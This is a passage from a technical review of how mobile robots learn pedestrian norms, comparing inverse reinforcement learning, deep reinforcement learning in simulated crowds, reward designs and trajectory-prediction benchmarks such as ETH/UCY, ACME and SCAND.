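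Each of these teams chose a different list of features. Vasquez and colleagues objected that researchers usually make this choice ad hoc, without testing the alternatives. They built software to vary the features and the learning algorithm separately, and compared two algorithms and several sets of features in large simulations. Baghi and Dudek cite the work as evidence that learned weights beat manually tuned ones. The choice of features also limits what any algorithm can learn. If no feature represents groups, the weights cannot penalize walking through them.

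### Neural-network rewards

A weighted sum is also limited because each feature counts for the same amount whatever the others are. Passing half a metre from someone carries the same penalty at low speed as at high speed, unless the engineer adds a feature for being close and fast at once. A neural network can learn such combinations by itself. The training hardly changes. The algorithm still compares what the model's walkers do with what the real ones did, and passes the difference back through the network to adjust its weights.

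In *Learning How Pedestrians Navigate* (2018), Fahad, Chen and Guo trained such a network on recordings from a business centre in Osaka, where sensors had tracked about 3.25 million pedestrians over 92 days. They drew two circles around each walker, with radii such as three and five metres, and divided the area into ten zones. The inputs record whether anyone is in each zone, how those people are moving, the overall crowding and the distance to the goal. A weighted sum of these roughly 75 inputs would have had about 75 weights, while the network has more than eight million.

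On 1,500 walks from the same building, averaging 16 metres, the computed path was on average 0.40 metres from the real one and ended 0.81 metres from where the person had been at that time. The program was given each walker's destination, which makes the task easier. Fahad and colleagues also show a group that splits to let two people through and then closes up again. The network reproduced this behaviour even though no input marks who belongs to a group. The researchers did not test the reward on a robot, and they describe their features as hand-crafted and plan to do without them.

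In *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a network on only 15 demonstrations by human experts. The network takes an overhead image of the scene, the recent paths of the robot and one person, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. It computes a map of rewards, and the robot follows the best path across that map. In a simulator, the robot had to get through a doorway while a person came the other way and refused to back off.

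In 13 new situations, with five runs of each, the robot succeeded 92% of the time. ORCA alone succeeded only in the three situations where no deadlock arose. Kathuria and colleagues also wrote a simple yielding rule, which sends a stuck robot back to its starting point to wait. This rule succeeded about 82% of the time and delayed the person roughly 20 seconds more than the learned behaviour did. It failed mainly in two situations where the starting point was in the person's way. The comparison shows that the demonstrations contained a detail missing from this rule, but not that the detail is impossible to write down, since a better rule would send the robot somewhere else.

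The learned version needed engineering as well. Fifteen demonstrations left most of the floor unvisited, so the team generated extra paths from nearby starting points. The extra paths made the reward map patchy, and the robot sometimes got stuck in a patch of high reward. Without an added term to smooth the map, the success rate was also about 82%. The team also had to mark where the demonstrator had stood still, because otherwise the robot would not have learned to wait.

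Networks thus learn how to combine features, and those that take images also learn some of the features themselves. But engineers cannot read the norm from a network's weights the way they can with Kim and Pineau's wheelchair. They can still display the reward map for a given scene, but they cannot list the scenes in which it will be wrong.

Partly for these reasons, researchers still use hand-chosen features. Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, use only four: changes of speed or direction, deviation from the velocity a person wants, closeness to others, and a term that rises steeply as the time to a predicted collision gets shorter. They learned the weights from 22 clips of a shopping-mall corridor, totaling less than two minutes. On recordings from a university campus, their predictions for the first four seconds were more accurate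 than those of Kretzschmar and colleagues.

After Gonon and Billard put the features on a common scale, the collision term in the model they later used on a robot had almost seven times the weight of the closeness term. The people in that corridor evidently minded being on a collision course with someone much more than having someone nearby. Personal-space penalties that depend only on distance don't capture this difference.

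### Is politeness easier to show than to define?

Baghi and Dudek tested something close to Pérez-Higueras's claim that demonstrating is easier than defining. They used recordings from a university campus to train one simulated robot on a learned reward and another on a hand-written one, then replaced individual pedestrians in other recordings with each robot. The robot with the learned reward entered people's personal space less often than the real pedestrians had, while the one with the hand-written reward entered it more often and rarely reached its goal without a collision.

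But the hand-written reward was a weak baseline. It penalised the robot only when its centre was within 0.4 metres of a pedestrian's, and in the outer half of that range the penalty as printed grows slightly with distance. The test counted intrusions at up to 0.5 and 1.2 metres. The learned reward used features that cover people up to a metre away, so it could discourage approaches that the hand-written one did not penalise. Chen and colleagues' penalty zones, which reach several metres, would have been a fairer comparison.

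The robot with the learned reward was also less intrusive than the people it had learned from. Baghi and Dudek suggest this is because many real pedestrians walk in groups and stay close to their friends, while the robot walks alone. Keeping more distance than people do is probably welcome in a robot, but here it was a side effect of leaving groups out of the features.

People still do much of the defining when they choose the features. Someone decided that time to collision matters, that two circles around a walker are enough, or that passing between friends should count as an event. The demonstrations replace the choice of weights, which is laborious to make by hand, as Lu's costmaps showed. Demonstrating a norm is therefore easier than defining it once somebody has described the situation in the right terms. Kathuria and colleagues' images reduce the need for such a description, but so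 far only for one doorway and one pedestrian.

Learning also depends on who gives the demonstrations. The maximum-entropy form allows for random mistakes, with people taking worse paths now and then, but it cannot detect a bad habit. If the 20% who took path A in the example above were looking at their phones and didn't notice the person standing there, the algorithm would still treat their inattention as a willingness to pass close. Kathuria and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on good demonstrations and that "good" is hard to measure and differs between tasks. Somebody has to pick out the polite examples, as developers must when they fit reward models for language models to human judgements. Picking examples is still easier than writing a formula, because people can often recognise rudeness that they couldn't define, but it requires some of the judgement that the method was supposed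 to make unnecessary.

Most of these models also assume that everyone cooperates. Kretzschmar and colleagues define cooperation as behaving so that everyone involved can reach their destination as comfortably as possible, and they accept that the assumption would fail in an evacuation. It can also fail in an ordinary corridor. Gonon and Billard ran their wheelchair five times among passers-by on a university campus, over about 15 metres each time. Four runs finished without interruption, but in the fifth the wheelchair tried to pass between two people who were standing too close together, one of whom had not seen it, and a supervisor had to stop it. Gonon and Billard attribute the failure to tracking errors, the wheelchair's limited ability to follow its plan, and the assumption that the distracted person would move.

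In those runs the pedestrians generally adapted more to the wheelchair than it did to them. Recordings of people walking among other people don't contain this imbalance, because they include no machine and the people in them meet as equals. Gonon and Billard's cost function gives everyone's effort the same weight, so a swerve by a pedestrian counts as much as a swerve by the robot. An engineer may well want the robot to do more than its share, as CoHAN does when it backs out of a narrow passage, but two pedestrians sharing a pavement will rarely demonstrate that.

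Demonstrating with the robot itself avoids part of the problem. Kretzschmar and colleagues recommend teaching by remote control where copying pedestrians would be undesirable, and Kim and Pineau's driver encountered people who were already reacting to a wheelchair. But this method produces far fewer examples. Kim and Pineau had less than an hour of driving to learn from, while the sensors in Osaka recorded millions of walks without the need for demonstrations.

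## Tests in simulated crowds

With deep reinforcement learning, a robot can learn to move through crowds in simulation, without demonstrations. It makes thousands of trips, bumps into simulated people along the way and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more reward. An engineer still has to write the reward and decide how the simulated people walk.

### State, action and reward

Several times a second, the program gives the robot a description of its situation, called the state. This usually covers the robot's own position, velocity and goal and the positions and velocities of people nearby, but not where those people want to go. The robot chooses an action, normally a speed and a direction. The simulator then moves everyone forward and returns a reward r. The robot's aim is to make the discounted sum of its rewards as large as possible:

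r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives, which favors faster trips. After each batch of trips, the training algorithm adjusts a neural network to make choices that led to high total rewards more likely.

*Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2020) uses a typical reward. In the table, d is the gap in metres between the robot and the nearest person.

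| Situation | Reward for this step | Numbers the team chose |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −20 | 20 |
| Gap under 0.25 metres | 2.5 × (d − 0.25) | 2.5 and 0.25 |
| Goal reached | 10 | 10 |
| Anything else | 2 × metres of progress towards the goal | 2 |

A robot that passes someone at 10 centimetres loses 0.375 in reward per step, so it would have to stay that close for 53 steps to lose as much as it does in one collision. The rewards for progress add up to about the same total on any route that keeps clear of people, so the only disadvantage of a detour is the delay.

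In the corridor from the first section, the robot that stays on the centre line leaves the pedestrian a gap of 0.25 metres. The penalty at that distance is zero, so moving over would not increase the robot's reward. The network may learn intricate ways of getting through a crowd, but the norm it learns to satisfy, that 25 centimetres is enough, was written by hand.

In *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds*, a study of animated crowds, Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues (2022) consider the reward arguably the hardest part to design and the most important. They observe that people differ on, for example, whether arriving two seconds earlier is worth a 5% higher risk of bumping into someone. Of the five common reward terms they collect from earlier work, only collision avoidance concerns anyone but the agent itself. The other four cover reaching the goal, approaching it, keeping a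 comfortable speed and arriving soon.

### From CADRL to DS-RNN

*Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) presents CADRL, short for collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning, one of the first prominent systems of this kind. Its network estimates the value of a situation involving two agents. If nothing goes wrong, the value is the discount factor γ raised to the product of the remaining time and the agent's preferred speed. With a γ of 0.9 and a preferred speed of one metre per second, being five seconds from the goal has a value of 0.59, and being six seconds away has a value of 0.53. At each step the agent compares 35 possible velocities, predicts where each would lead, and chooses the one with the best outcome.

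The network first learned from 500 paths that ORCA had generated. It then learned from simulated encounters between two agents that both used it. In random tests with eight agents, CADRL's agents arrived on average 0.54 seconds later than they would have by going straight to their goals at full speed, compared with 0.96 seconds for ORCA's.

The reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and coming too close. Agents trained on it alone were pushy, and often headed straight for their goals and left the other agent to yield. The team subtracted 0.1 from the training value whenever an agent arrived less than one second late while the other arrived more than two seconds late. With the numbers above, an agent five seconds from its goal would lose as much from this penalty as from a delay of about 1.8 seconds. The engineers had to add the penalty by hand, and it is a clear case of considerateness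 because it penalizes an agent for delaying someone else.

Chen and colleagues' keep-right penalty is part of SA-CADRL ("socially aware" CADRL), the successor to CADRL. The penalty has zones for oncoming, overtaking and crossing encounters. The next table gives the share of encounters that followed the right-hand convention (pass on the right, overtake on the left) in 200 random two-agent tests, and the average delay compared with going straight to the goal.

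| Policy | Passing | Crossing | Overtaking | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 55% | 49% | 50% | 0.46 s |
| SA-CADRL without a norm penalty | 90% | 68% | 37% | 0.27 s |
| SA-CADRL with left-hand penalty | 2% | 15% | 14% | 0.30 s |
| SA-CADRL with right-hand penalty | 98% | 85% | 83% | 0.31 s |

Without the penalty, the agents usually passed on the right but also overtook on the right, which mixes the two conventions. Either penalty produced the intended convention and added three or four hundredths of a second per trip. Compliance was lower with four agents, at 88% for passing on the right and 70% for overtaking on the left. An agent breaks the convention when following it would take too long, and the size of the penalty determines how much delay the agent accepts.

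During training, the program mirrored some of the practice trips from left to right, because otherwise some policies still used the wrong side after 2,000 rounds. The team used the same zones to define the penalties and to measure compliance, so the table shows that the agents learned the rule they were given, but not that a pedestrian would recognise it.

CADRL considers one neighbour at a time, so an agent may dodge the nearest person and head into another. SARL, which Changan Chen and other researchers published in 2019, addresses this by giving each pedestrian an attention score that weights how much that person matters to the robot's next move (described in Sigal, Lin and Moon, 2023, *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Training Regimes for Social Robot Navigation*). SARL also accounts for how pedestrians affect one another and, like CADRL, begins by learning from ORCA's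 paths.

Liu and colleagues' system, DS-RNN, followed in 2020. It keeps a memory of how people have moved relative to the robot. The team trained it from scratch, arguing that a network that starts from ORCA inherits ORCA's faults. Among 20 simulated people, its successful trips took 15.5 seconds on average, compared with 19.7 for ORCA and 41.8 for CADRL.

### Who the simulated pedestrians are

Most of these simulated pedestrians follow ORCA or the social force model. *NavIsaacLab* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compares seven earlier test platforms, five of which move pedestrians with one or both of these models. A robot trained on such a platform learns from pedestrians whose behavior was written by engineers, so the norms it learns can be indirectly hand-designed.

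The circularity is clearest in *Robot Crowd Navigation in Dynamic Environment with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2023). They wanted a robot to learn from stored experience so that it would not have to collide with people during training. They generated this experience by using ORCA to steer both the robot and the pedestrians, with some random noise in the robot's movements. Real people's behaviour entered the data only through the assumptions in ORCA's formula.

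ORCA pedestrians who can see the robot always make their half of the correction needed to avoid a collision. A robot trained among them can learn that people get out of the way, and a typical reward does not penalize it for the detours they make. Liu and colleagues say they made the robot invisible to their simulated pedestrians, who avoided only one another, so that it could not earn a high reward by forcing everyone to yield.

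A robot that itself uses ORCA is badly suited to such a crowd, because it makes half of each correction and nobody makes the other half. In Liu and colleagues' crowds, which included groups standing still, the ORCA robot often ran out of time, and more often as the crowds grew.

Making the robot invisible to simulated people also limits what it can learn. They never respond to it during training, so it cannot discover that people will part if it edges forward, or that a late swerve confuses them. Liu and colleagues concede that this makes the robot's social awareness hard to measure. The robot also learns nothing about cooperation, which made such a difference in Trautman and colleagues' cafeteria study. Training in a crowd that always cooperates has a different problem, because the robot can learn to push.

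Mavrogiannis and colleagues' survey found another sign that tests in simulated crowds can reward the wrong behaviour. According to Sigal and colleagues, the survey tested a robot that drove straight towards its goal and stopped whenever a pedestrian came too close. It arrived sooner than robots that used ORCA, although it never steered around anyone and the simulated people had to do all the steering.

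### Moving a robot to a different crowd

A robot that has learned the habits of one pedestrian model should perform worse among pedestrians who follow another. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Crowd-Aware Robot Navigation for Pedestrians with Multiple Collision Avoidance Strategies*. In one scenario, they placed robots and pedestrians around a circle, with 500 different layouts for each type of crowd. A robot that used ORCA reached its goal in 86% of runs among ORCA pedestrians and in 22% among social-force pedestrians. The scene was otherwise the same, so nearly all of the drop comes from pedestrians not moving according to ORCA's assumptions.

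Learned policies also had an advantage in the kind of crowd they trained in. The policy trained among ORCA pedestrians did better with them than the policy trained among social-force pedestrians, and the reverse held in social-force crowds. Neither did well when it shared the circle with copies of itself. A third policy, trained with both kinds of pedestrian, beat the other two in every test, including the one with copies. Its success rate was between 94% and almost 100% in the four crowds of simulated people.

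SARL's developers evaluated it in the setting where it had trained, a circle of four metres' radius with five ORCA pedestrians. ORCA itself had an almost perfect success rate there. Sigal and colleagues then tested both methods in larger or denser crowds that mixed ORCA with social-force pedestrians. ORCA's success rate fell to 36%, while SARL's was 83%.

The team then changed SARL's training to try to improve it. Mixing the two pedestrian models alone raised its success rate only to 84%, and moving from an easy layout to one in which some pedestrians stood still alone lowered it to 80%. Together, the two changes raised it to 95% and cut the share of time the robot spent within 20 centimetres of someone from 21% to 13%. But the same combination left CADRL roughly unchanged, at 74%, and made a third system worse, so varied pedestrians help only a network that can learn from the variety. The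 test pedestrians followed the same two models as the training pedestrians, so SARL may not reach 95% among people who walk differently.

Another approach is to assume less about pedestrians. *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later work in the CADRL line, attributes much of its improvement in larger groups to relaxing the assumptions about how other agents behave. Anas, Ong and Malik (2023) go further in *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Mapless Crowd Navigation*, where the robot trains among obstacles that ignore it completely. It then reached its goal in all ten runs of each of four new situations, with 20 obstacles crossing its path, coming towards it, moving ahead of it or wandering at random. This result is less impressive because the obstacles still ignored the robot and moved at about four centimetres per second, a fifth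 of the robot's top speed.

### Crowds built from recordings

Other researchers have replaced the hand-written pedestrians with ones based on data. In NavIsaacLab, a model trained on recorded trajectories generates each pedestrian's path. A second model, trained on motion-capture recordings, moves the pedestrian's joints, so a robot's simulated camera can show which way a person's body is turned.

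Xia and colleagues compared this crowd with an otherwise identical one in which the social force model generated the paths. The pedestrians with learned paths succeeded 89% of the time, against 74% for the others, and collided with each other less than half as often. This shows that they walk more competently, but not whether they react to a robot as real people do. The robot's reward is still hand-written, with 20 points for reaching the goal, −20 for a collision and a penalty that starts at 0.9 metres.

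In *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took walking-tour videos from the internet, extracted the paths of everyone in view and replayed them around a simulated robot instead of using a pedestrian model. This gave them 33.8 hours of training material from 12 cities. The replayed people cannot react to the robot, but a policy trained with them did better overall than policies trained with social-force pedestrians or with a learned pedestrian model that does react. In an independent simulator, it succeeded in 81.2% of runs, compared with 75.0% for the best competing policy.

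The replayed crowd has its own bias. The people in the videos had already made room for the person holding the camera, and the robot starts close to that person's route, so it benefits from some of that space.

Training against more realistic pedestrians may not even produce better robots. Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, using simulated drivers on a motorway and simulated people handing over an object. They scored each model of human behaviour on how closely it matched recordings, then trained robots against it. The realism scores did not consistently predict which robots would perform best. Even when the team knew exactly how the people in the final test would behave, training against different behaviour sometimes gave a better result. The same may not hold in crowds, where people constantly affect one another, but the work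 casts doubt on the idea that realism alone will fix the problem.

### From the simulator to real floors

Policies trained in simulation have worked on real robots. Chen and colleagues ran SA-CADRL on a vehicle that moved at about walking speed through a university building, among uninvolved students and tourists. The vehicle drove to ten random destinations, typically more than 50 metres apart, and about ten people a minute came within two metres of it. A safety driver walked behind and never had to intervene. Wang and colleagues' robot succeeded in 19 of 20 real-world trials without further training.

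Other trials are weaker evidence. Xia and colleagues describe two runs, one in a school corridor and one in a lobby. Yao and colleagues' robot handled most situations but in a few cases failed to avoid a pedestrian directly in front of it. In Anas and colleagues' real-world test, the crowd was four small robots that people steered by remote control.

These results suggest that findings from simulation can apply outside it. However, they mostly measure whether the robot arrived safely, which it may do partly because irritated pedestrians step out of its way.

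### Measuring considerateness in a simulator

Success rates are also hard to compare, because the robots are not all designed to satisfy the same norm. The last column of the table gives the penalty for one step at the distance used in the corridor example.

| Team | Reaching the goal | Collision | Closeness penalty starts at | Penalty at 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 10 | −20 | 0.25 m | 0 |
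| Zhou and colleagues | 1 | −0.25 | 0.2 m | 0 |
| Yao and colleagues | 500 | −500 | 1 m | −37.5 |
| Xia and colleagues | 20 | −20 | 0.9 m | −0.325 |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 | −5 | No penalty | 0 |

At 25 centimetres from a pedestrian, Yao and colleagues' robot would lose as much reward in about 13 steps as it gets for reaching its goal, and Xia and colleagues' robot would in about 62. The other three robots could stay at that distance indefinitely without a closeness penalty. The four distances are guesses about what people mind, and none of the five rewards includes the time pedestrians lose.

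Measures of politeness have similar weaknesses. Sigal and colleagues count a person as uncomfortable when the robot is within 20 centimetres, less than half the width of Hall's intimate zone. Anas and colleagues use a "social score", the percentage of steps on which the robot is not on course to hit someone soon, and they warn that it can mislead. A robot that spends ten steps on such a course scores 80 if its trip takes 50 steps and 95 if it takes 200, so a long stretch through empty space makes it look more polite.

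Simulation can still test some aspects of considerateness well. An engineer can check whether a robot keeps to the side it was told to keep to, or identify a pushy policy before the robot meets anyone. The engineer can also run the same crowd with and without the robot and add up how much the robot delays everyone else. No street experiment can make that comparison exactly. But the total would depend on how the simulated pedestrians give way, and it would leave out discomfort that doesn't slow anyone down. Jafari and colleagues' volunteers were less comfortable when the robot drove faster, even though it steered around them. A simulated pedestrian has no such reaction unless someone has written it into the model or fitted it to people's ratings.

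## Tests on recorded pedestrians

With recordings of real pedestrians, engineers don't have to guess how people walk, as they do when they simulate a crowd. Researchers use the recordings for two kinds of test. In one, a program gets the first few seconds of someone's walk and predicts the next few. In the other, it gets sensor data from a robot that a person was steering and has to choose the same path as that person. Both tests score the program on how closely it matches what the person did, so a different choice scores worse even if it would have been just as considerate.

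### The recordings

Most work on prediction uses two small sets of overhead recordings called ETH and UCY. Together they cover five scenes on university campuses and in pedestrian zones and last less than 42 minutes. Newer sets are much longer, and some come from a robot's own sensors.

| Recordings | Year | Length | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 2009 | 25 minutes | 650 pedestrian tracks |
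| UCY | 2007 | 16.5 minutes | 786 pedestrian tracks |
| SCAND | 2022 | 8.7 hours | 138 drives by remote-controlled robots, 40 km |
| MuSoHu | 2023 | About 20 hours | About 300 walks by 13 people wearing sensors, 100 km |
| ACME | 2026 | 43.5 hours from overhead, 29 hours from robots | 72,100 pedestrian tracks, plus drives by seven robots |

*Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022) records four people steering a wheeled robot and a legged one around the University of Texas at Austin. The drivers walked about two metres behind the robot and chose busy times, including two football match days. Karnan and colleagues warn that the drives may reflect local habits, such as keeping right and overtaking on the left, because they all took place in one city.

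Driving robots around for hours is expensive, so Nguyen, Nazeri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation*, recorded people instead. Volunteers in and around Washington wore a helmet fitted with a laser scanner and cameras. They often walked the same route three times, once casually, once normally and once in a rush. The helmet sits higher than most robots' sensors and bobs with every step, so a robot that learns from these walks has to cope with the difference. But the walks avoid a complication in SCAND, where pedestrians may have reacted to the operator behind the robot as well as to the robot.

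Marpally and colleagues collected ACME at eight sites in five countries. The Spanish site recorded no overhead video, so the pedestrian tracks come from four countries. Nearly three-quarters of the tracks come from two sites, a university in Singapore and a science museum in Japan.

### Scoring a prediction

In the standard test, a program receives eight positions of a pedestrian, spread over 3.2 seconds, and predicts the next 12, which cover 4.8 seconds. The displacement error d is the distance in metres between a predicted position and the actual one. Researchers report its average and its final value:

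average displacement error = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₂) / 12

final displacement error = d₁₂

Suppose a program gets a pedestrian's direction right but overestimates their speed by 10 centimetres per second. Its prediction runs another 4 centimetres ahead at each step, so the final error is 48 centimetres and the average error is 26 centimetres. Researchers would count a gap of 5 centimetres between two models' averages as clear progress, but it corresponds to an error of only about 2 centimetres per second in walking speed.

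Many researchers let a model predict 20 paths and count only the one closest to the real path. They use this "best-of-20" score because a pedestrian approaching a robot in a corridor, for example, may pass on either side, and a model shouldn't be penalized for predicting both. But the score does not show whether the model correctly predicted which side was likelier, and a robot has to act before it is clear which path the person will take.

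The two scores can differ greatly. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports both for four recent models on ETH and UCY. Their average errors are 0.48 to 0.54 metres with one guess and 0.20 to 0.22 metres with the best of 20. The newest model, MoRE, beats its predecessor by two centimetres with the best of 20 guesses but by only a millimetre with a single guess.

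### A straight line against neural networks

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, tested a predictor that needs no training. It assumes that a pedestrian will keep moving at the speed and in the direction given by their last two positions. The researchers compared it with neural networks, including two of the best at the time, RED and SR-LSTM. They trained the networks on four of the five ETH and UCY scenes, tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each scene. The table gives the average displacement errors in metres when each model makes one prediction per pedestrian.

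| Predictor | Mean of five scenes | Hotel scene |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| RED | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| SR-LSTM | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Small network, given positions | 0.74 | 1.59 |
| Small network, given movements | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Small network, given randomly rotated movements | 0.42 | 0.30 |

The straight line had the lowest average error, but nearly all of its lead over RED came from the Hotel scene. In each of the other four scenes, their errors differed by no more than two centimetres.

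Most people in the Hotel scene walk up and down the picture, while most people in the other scenes walk across it. A network that receives positions as coordinates can learn that people at certain coordinates tend to head in certain directions, which Schöller and colleagues call an "environmental prior". The networks had learned the layout of the training scenes from the paths, without being given a map, and this caused errors in their predictions for the Hotel scene.

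The last two rows of the table support this explanation. When the researchers gave the small network each pedestrian's movements instead of positions, it could no longer connect places with directions, and its error at the hotel fell from 1.59 to 0.45 metres. It could still learn that people mostly walk sideways, but rotating each training path by a random angle largely prevented this, and the error fell to 0.30 metres.

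The straight line also did well when each method made 20 guesses and was scored on its best one. Schöller and colleagues produced the guesses by varying the line's direction at random, typically by up to 25 degrees. Its error was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for a network called Social GAN. The random variation cut the straight line's error by more than a quarter, although it added no knowledge of pedestrians.

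The networks predicted no better when given information about other people, which is more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn social norms from these recordings. The small network's error rose from 0.42 to 0.47 metres when it received the past movements of the 12 nearest pedestrians. Even when the researchers gave it those neighbours' actual future paths, the error was 0.44 metres, and in one case it predicted a path straight through people who were standing still.

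Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions are either too complex to predict or too rare to affect the average much. Rarity is probably at least part of the reason, since Kretzschmar and colleagues' model of joint movement beat its rivals on recordings in which people often crossed paths. But most walks in ETH and UCY involve no obvious interaction, so a model can score well on them without learning how people make way for one another.

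Newer models are more accurate than the straight line on this benchmark. On the best of 20 guesses, the four models above have errors of 0.20 to 0.22 metres, compared with 0.28 for the straight line. With one guess, the model in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba* (2026) has an error of 0.29 metres, compared with 0.39 for the straight line, though it still rounds off sharp turns. The four models' single-guess errors are higher than 0.39, but the comparison isn't exact because Schöller and colleagues also counted people who left the scene after as few as two predicted steps, when errors have had little time to grow.

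Simple rules have also improved. In *TrajEvo* (2025), a language model repeatedly rewrote short prediction rules and kept those that worked. The best existing rule in the comparison was the straight line with random variation, which did better than the social force model. The neural network MoFlow was still more accurate than the new rules on ETH and UCY, but *TrajEvo* presents the new rules' main strength as generalising to other data.

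### The same models on ACME

Marpally and colleagues took five models trained on ETH and UCY and tested them on ACME without further training. The table gives average displacement errors in metres for the best of 20 predictions. The last column is the error for moving people on ACME divided by the error on ETH and UCY.

| Model | ETH and UCY | ACME, everyone | ACME, moving people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
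| Social GAN (2018) | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2.2 |
| AgentFormer (2021) | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| SGNet (2022) | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 3.2 |
| TUTR (2023) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 2.5 |
| MoFlow (2025) | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.6 |

The figures for everyone understate the drop in accuracy because they include people who are standing still, who are easy to predict, with errors close to zero. Judging by the gap between the two ACME columns, they made up a little under half of the test cases. Nearly everyone in ETH and UCY is walking, so the figures for moving people are the fairer comparison. By that measure, every model's error at least doubled.

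Part of the drop may be overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data that do not hold elsewhere. SGNet shows the clearest sign of this. It beats the much older Social GAN by 12 centimetres on ETH and UCY, but by only one centimetre on ACME, or four among moving people. If ACME were only harder, both models would have got worse by roughly the same factor, so most of SGNet's advantage was probably specific to ETH and UCY.

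For the other models, the cause is harder to determine. ACME's pedestrians vary more in speed than those in any other dataset Marpally and colleagues compared. Some are museum visitors who wander and stop at exhibits, and others are queueing for food. Such people would be hard for any model to predict. But overfitting that affected all five models equally would produce the same pattern.

Marpally and colleagues do not report two tests that would help to separate the causes. The first is to train a model on one part of ACME and test it on the rest, where much better results would suggest overfitting. The second is to check whether the straight-line predictor's error also doubles on ACME. That would suggest harder data, because a predictor with no training cannot overfit.

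Evidence from other recordings is mixed. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey, finds that motion models trained on one dataset do not generalise well to others, and that the field has no standard test across datasets. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) works towards such a test by measuring how similar 24 datasets are and checking whether similarity predicts how well a model will transfer. It treats each of the five ETH and UCY scenes as a separate dataset, which makes sense given the earlier results from the hotel scene.

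Some improvements do carry over. MoRE also trained on ETH and UCY, and its final error on drone footage from another source was 15% lower than its predecessor's. *Envisioning the Future, One Step at a Time* (2026) describes a general model that predicts motion directly from images. It didn't train on ETH or UCY, but it is competitive there with specialised models that did. Broader training data may therefore reduce the problem, though a lower displacement error doesn't guarantee that people near a robot will be more comfortable.

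### Copying the driver

A robot can also learn from recordings without predicting anyone. Behaviour cloning treats each recorded moment as a question with an answer. The question is the situation s, such as the last two seconds of laser scans, and the answer is the action a that the driver took. Training adjusts the policy π to make the average of

‖π(s) − a‖²

as small as possible over all the recorded moments. The method needs no reward function and no model of pedestrians.

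This formula works badly when there are two good actions. Suppose half the drivers steer round a standing person on the left and half on the right. The action with the smallest average squared error lies in the middle, so the cloned robot drives straight at the person. Small mistakes can also build up. If the robot drifts slightly off the driver's path, it may reach a position no driver was ever in, where it has no example to follow.

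Karnan and colleagues found that cloning could still work well in simple encounters. They trained a policy on SCAND and compared it with move_base, a widely used planner that treats people as obstacles and has no social rules. Fourteen participants faced a legged robot, once while standing in its way and once while walking towards it. They rated the cloned policy 4.39 out of 5 for social compliance and the planner 2.86. The questionnaire explained social compliance as how considerate the robot was of their presence.

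The same recordings show that drivers do not all behave alike. Karnan and colleagues trained a network to tell from ten seconds of data which of two people was driving along the same campus road. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that there is more than one socially compliant way to drive. The network also received the joystick commands, so some of the difference may have been in how each driver handled the joystick. Even so, the result makes it doubtful that any one drive is the only correct answer.

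### A planner with no social rules

In *Rethinking Social Robot Navigation*, Raj, Hu and colleagues (2023) used SCAND to ask how often a robot needs social rules. They replayed the recorded sensor data to move_base, gave it a goal ten metres further along the driver's path, and compared the path it planned with the driver's. They measured the difference using the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point on either path to the nearest point on the other. They counted the planner's path as socially compliant if this distance was below one metre.

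Move_base passed this test in over 80% of cases, and three planners with hand-written social rules did worse. *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (Karnan, 2024), a fuller account of the same work, gives about 75% for CoHAN and for another human-aware planner, and 60% for move_base with an added layer of Gaussians around people, like the ones Lu used. The researchers ran all four planners on their default settings, so better tuning might have changed the order. The drivers may also have been willing to pass closer to people than the Gaussians allowed.

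But a limit of one metre is generous. In the 2.5-metre corridor from the first section, a robot half a metre wide can move at most one metre from the centre line before it touches a wall. The robot that stays in the middle and leaves the pedestrian 25 centimetres would therefore pass almost wherever the driver had gone. The measure also ignores time, so a robot that waits for someone gets the same score as one that pushes ahead along the same line. When Karnan compared speed and steering commands instead of paths, move_base matched the drivers in only about 60% of cases.

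Easy cases also make up most of the 80%. For much of the 8.7 hours, nobody was in the robot's way, and any sensible planner would have gone where the driver went. In roughly 5% of cases, the planned path was more than three metres from the driver's. Raj and colleagues looked at 50 of these and found that they often called for judgement that the planner lacks. In one, the robot had to approach a queue carefully and expect the people in it to make room. A pedestrian's opinion of a robot may depend mainly on moments like this, which hardly affect the average.

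Replaying a recording also fixes how everyone else behaves, as it did in Wang and colleagues' training crowds. If the planner had edged towards the queue, the replay could not show whether the people in it would have moved aside. Raj and colleagues note in a footnote that the driver's path may not be the only compliant one. A planner can therefore fail their test by passing someone politely on the other side.

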